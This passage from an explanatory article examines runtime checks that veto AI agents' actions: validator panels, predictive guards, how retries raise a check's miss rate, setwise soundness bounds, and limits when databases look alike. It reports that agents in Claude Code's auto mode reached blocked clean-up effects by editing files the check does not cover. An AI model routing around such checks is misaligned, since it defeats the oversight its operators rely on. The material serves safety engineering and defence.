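He and Yu use a panel of validator models instead of a single one. The validators have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and come from different model families. On invented changes to cloud systems, a single validator approved 18.5 percent of the unsafe proposals, while the panel approved 0.3 percent. The panel added a median delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk.

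The panel's members could share mistakes, as the five versions of TaxiNet did. Three validators that each wrongly approved 18.5 percent of unsafe proposals would all approve the same unsafe proposal 0.6 percent of the time if their mistakes were independent, but 18.5 percent of the time if they always made the same mistakes. He and Yu therefore assume that models from the same family fail together unless there is evidence otherwise. Their safety figures also exclude ambiguous proposals, the kind on which Anthropic's check did badly.

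### Predicting danger several steps ahead

Some commands cause harm only later. *SafePred* (2026) gives the example of deleting old logs, which makes future audits impossible. It uses a model to predict the short-term and long-term consequences of an action before the agent takes it. *DreamGuard* (2026) needs less computing because it replaces this kind of reasoning with a small neural network that keeps a running estimate of the risk.

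*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) makes predictions from records of an agent's earlier behaviour. Suppose a household robot must never leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The developers describe each moment by a few facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. They then count how often one situation follows another. In the paper's example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and it turned the stove on next 31 of those times, which gives a probability of about 17 percent.

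From these probabilities, the check calculates the chance that the robot will stay safe. If the developers require at least 90 percent and the calculation gives 86 percent, the check adds a warning to the model's instructions. The robot can then turn off the stove before it leaves.

In household tasks, such warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 percent, and the agent completed 80 percent as many tasks as before. Stopping the agent instead of warning it reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 percent, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with warnings. Warnings are less reliable than stopping the agent because the model may not act on them. The calculation took less than 50 milliseconds.

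The researchers also tested the method on seven scenarios with the Apollo driving software. At the setting that raised no false alarms, the check predicted every violation, up to 15.8 seconds ahead. But in three scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation, too late for most responses. A stricter setting extended the longest warning to 38.7 seconds. The researchers had only 30 recorded runs per scenario, far fewer than they would need to guarantee that the probabilities were accurate.

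### Several attempts at one check

After a veto, Claude Code sends the agent the reason, and the agent looks for another way to do the task. A false intervention therefore usually leads to only a single retry, but the check can also make a mistake on each retry.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, analyse this problem mathematically. Suppose that a check wrongly admits 5 percent of dangerous proposals, and that an agent makes *k* dangerous proposals until one passes. If the check's errors are independent, the probability that one passes is 1 − 0.95*ᵏ*:

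| Attempts | Chance that a dangerous proposal passes |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |

The agent doesn't have to be trying to defeat the check. It only has to keep looking for a way to finish its task.

The chance of at least one error depends on how the errors are related. It stays at 5 percent if the check errs on all ten proposals or none, and rises to 10 × 5 = 50 percent if no two errors ever occur together. Simplex avoids the problem because its untrusted controller proposes one command at a time and doesn't retry.

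Claude Code limits retries by stopping the agent after 3 vetoes in a row or 20 in a session. If the check misses 17 percent of dangerous commands and its errors are independent, an agent that makes three dangerous attempts in a row still has a 43 percent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.83³). The true figure is probably lower, because successive attempts tend to be similar.

### Certifying a whole set of actions

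In Wan and colleagues' solution, the check determines the set of permitted actions before it receives any proposal. Engineers then limit the probability that this set contains *any* dangerous action, rather than the error on each proposal. Wan and colleagues call this setwise soundness.

Suppose the set has a 5 percent chance of containing a dangerous action. In the other 95 percent of cases, every action in the set is safe, so an agent can't get anything dangerous through, however many attempts it makes. When the set does contain a dangerous action, an agent might not propose it, but the worst possible agent always will. The highest risk any agent can cause is therefore exactly the probability that the set contains a dangerous action. Setwise soundness is thus both sufficient and necessary for a limit that holds for every agent.

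The water tank's shield works this way, because its table lists the permitted valve positions in advance. With only ten possible commands, engineers could also limit the overall chance of error by testing each command more strictly. If each test had an error rate of 0.5 percent, the chance of any error among the ten would be at most 5 percent.

A language model can write an unlimited number of different commands, so engineers have to define the permitted set by a general rule. For example, the rule could permit commands that only read data and commands that can affect only a test database. A rule that blocks deletion by searching for `rm` gives the same answer however often the agent retries a command, but it doesn't reliably prevent deletion because it permits every other way of deleting a file. An agent whose first command fails may well try one of the others.

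For a whole session, Wan and colleagues prove that the probability of breaking the safety requirement is at most

Γ + *ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + … + *ε*ₜ + *η*,

where *t* is the number of steps. The terms cover three kinds of error:

- Γ is the probability that the check is ever wrong about the situation, meaning that the true state is not among those it considers possible.
- Each *ε* is the probability that, at one step, the check permits an action that is unsafe in some state it considers possible.
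- *η* is the risk left over from the safety analysis done beforehand, for example that the fallback fails.

If each *ε* is 0.1 percent, the middle terms add up to 100 percent after 1,000 commands, which makes the limit uninformative. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed calculation that permits only actions that are safe in every possible state. This makes each *ε* zero. If Γ is 0.5 percent and *η* is 0.1 percent, the risk for the whole session is then at most 0.6 percent, however often the agent retries.

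### Replacing the model behind the agent

The guaranteed limit on risk does not depend on the agent, so it still holds if developers retrain the language model or replace it in the middle of a session. A worse model would propose more actions outside the permitted set, so the user would see more vetoes and fewer finished tasks.

A miss rate like Anthropic's 17 percent may not hold for another model, because it was measured on commands that particular models wrote, and another model may write different ones. In Lim and Neo's tests, each of the three models did worse than the other two on a different kind of overreach. Developers who rely on a measured miss rate need to measure it again for each new model.

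The agent also mustn't be able to loosen the check. It may suggest a smaller set of actions, since each of those has still passed the check. But if the check skipped its calculation whenever the agent reported high confidence, a confidently wrong agent could get any action approved. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review of run-time checks for robots and vehicles, likewise warns that a model's confidence in an action doesn't certify that it is safe.

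### Two databases that look alike

Wan and colleagues' second result is that a check must permit a command equally often in any two situations it can't distinguish. Suppose an agent proposes to delete every table in a database, which is routine in a test copy but disastrous in the live (production) database. If the check receives the same information about both, it can't permit the command in one more often than in the other. A check that permits it in at most 1 percent of production cases must therefore refuse it in at least 99 percent of test cases, so it can't be both reliable and useful here.

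The general result is

*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1.

Here *α* is the probability of permitting a dangerous action on the production database, and *β* is the probability of refusing the useful deletion on the test database. The number *δ* measures how well the check can distinguish the two databases, from 0 if it can't to 1 if it always can. The probability of permitting the deletion can be at most *δ* higher on the test database than on the production one, because any gap must come from a difference the check can detect. So 1 − *β* is at most *α* + *δ*.

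Suppose that 90 percent of test databases carry the label "test", no production databases do, and the two kinds are otherwise identical. Then *δ* is 0.9. A check that permits deletion only when the label is present blocks every deletion of a production database and 10 percent of the legitimate deletions. No check that blocks every production deletion can block fewer legitimate ones.

Labelling 90 percent of the *production* databases instead also gives a *δ* of 0.9, but it works much less well because an unlabelled database could then be either kind. The check would have to either refuse deletion on every unlabelled database, including all the test ones, or accept a mistake in 10 percent of production cases.

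Giving the check more information helps, but using a more capable model or a panel of them doesn't if the information stays the same. Anthropic's check now receives the project's current status before a command that could discard unsaved changes, so it can identify what would be lost. In other cases Anthropic deliberately accepts that the check lacks information. For example, the check doesn't receive the output of earlier commands, so it can't determine whether an agent found a job's name in a list or made it up.

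If the check can't get more information, Wan and colleagues leave three options:

1. **Remove the dangerous case beforehand.** If the agent's password works only on test databases, the check never has to tell the two apart. Replit's separation of its databases does this.
2. **Permit only what is safe in both cases.** The agent could read either database but delete nothing.
3. **Use the fallback.** The agent could stop and ask someone who knows which database it is.

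The first option interferes least with daily use, since the agent can still run commands freely on the test database. The third works only if the person checks the command before approving it, and in Anthropic's experiment most testers approved the dangerous command.

### What the guarantee assumes

The most important assumption is that every action the agent takes is either in the permitted set or comes from the fallback. If the agent can act without going through the check, the limit no longer holds, however good the check is.

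Ji and colleagues found such a gap in Claude Code's auto mode. Of the 253 actions in their test that changed something, 93 (36.8 percent) were edits to project files, which the check doesn't cover. When the usual command for a clean-up task was unavailable, agents often achieved the same effect by editing the relevant file, though they weren't trying to avoid the check. Anthropic had exempted these edits because users can review them through version control, but some were as dangerous as the commands the check covers.

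The guarantee also assumes that engineers have correctly worked out which actions are safe in each state and have a fallback that works. Wan and colleagues leave both tasks to the earlier safety analysis. For a pump or an aircraft, engineers can derive the safe actions from physics. For a software agent, which actions are safe often depends on what the user meant, and no one has a formula for that. The guarantee is therefore easier to apply to requirements that don't depend on the user's intention, such as never writing to the production database.

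Stopping is usually a safe fallback for software, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database can leave it unusable. The check might have to approve the whole move in advance or have a tested way to undo it.

Finally, the proof covers only systems in which every action passes through a single check. An agent that can run commands, send emails and start other agents may have a separate check for each. Wan and colleagues say engineers would have to redo the calculation for such a system, because the information available to one check can depend on actions that passed only through another.
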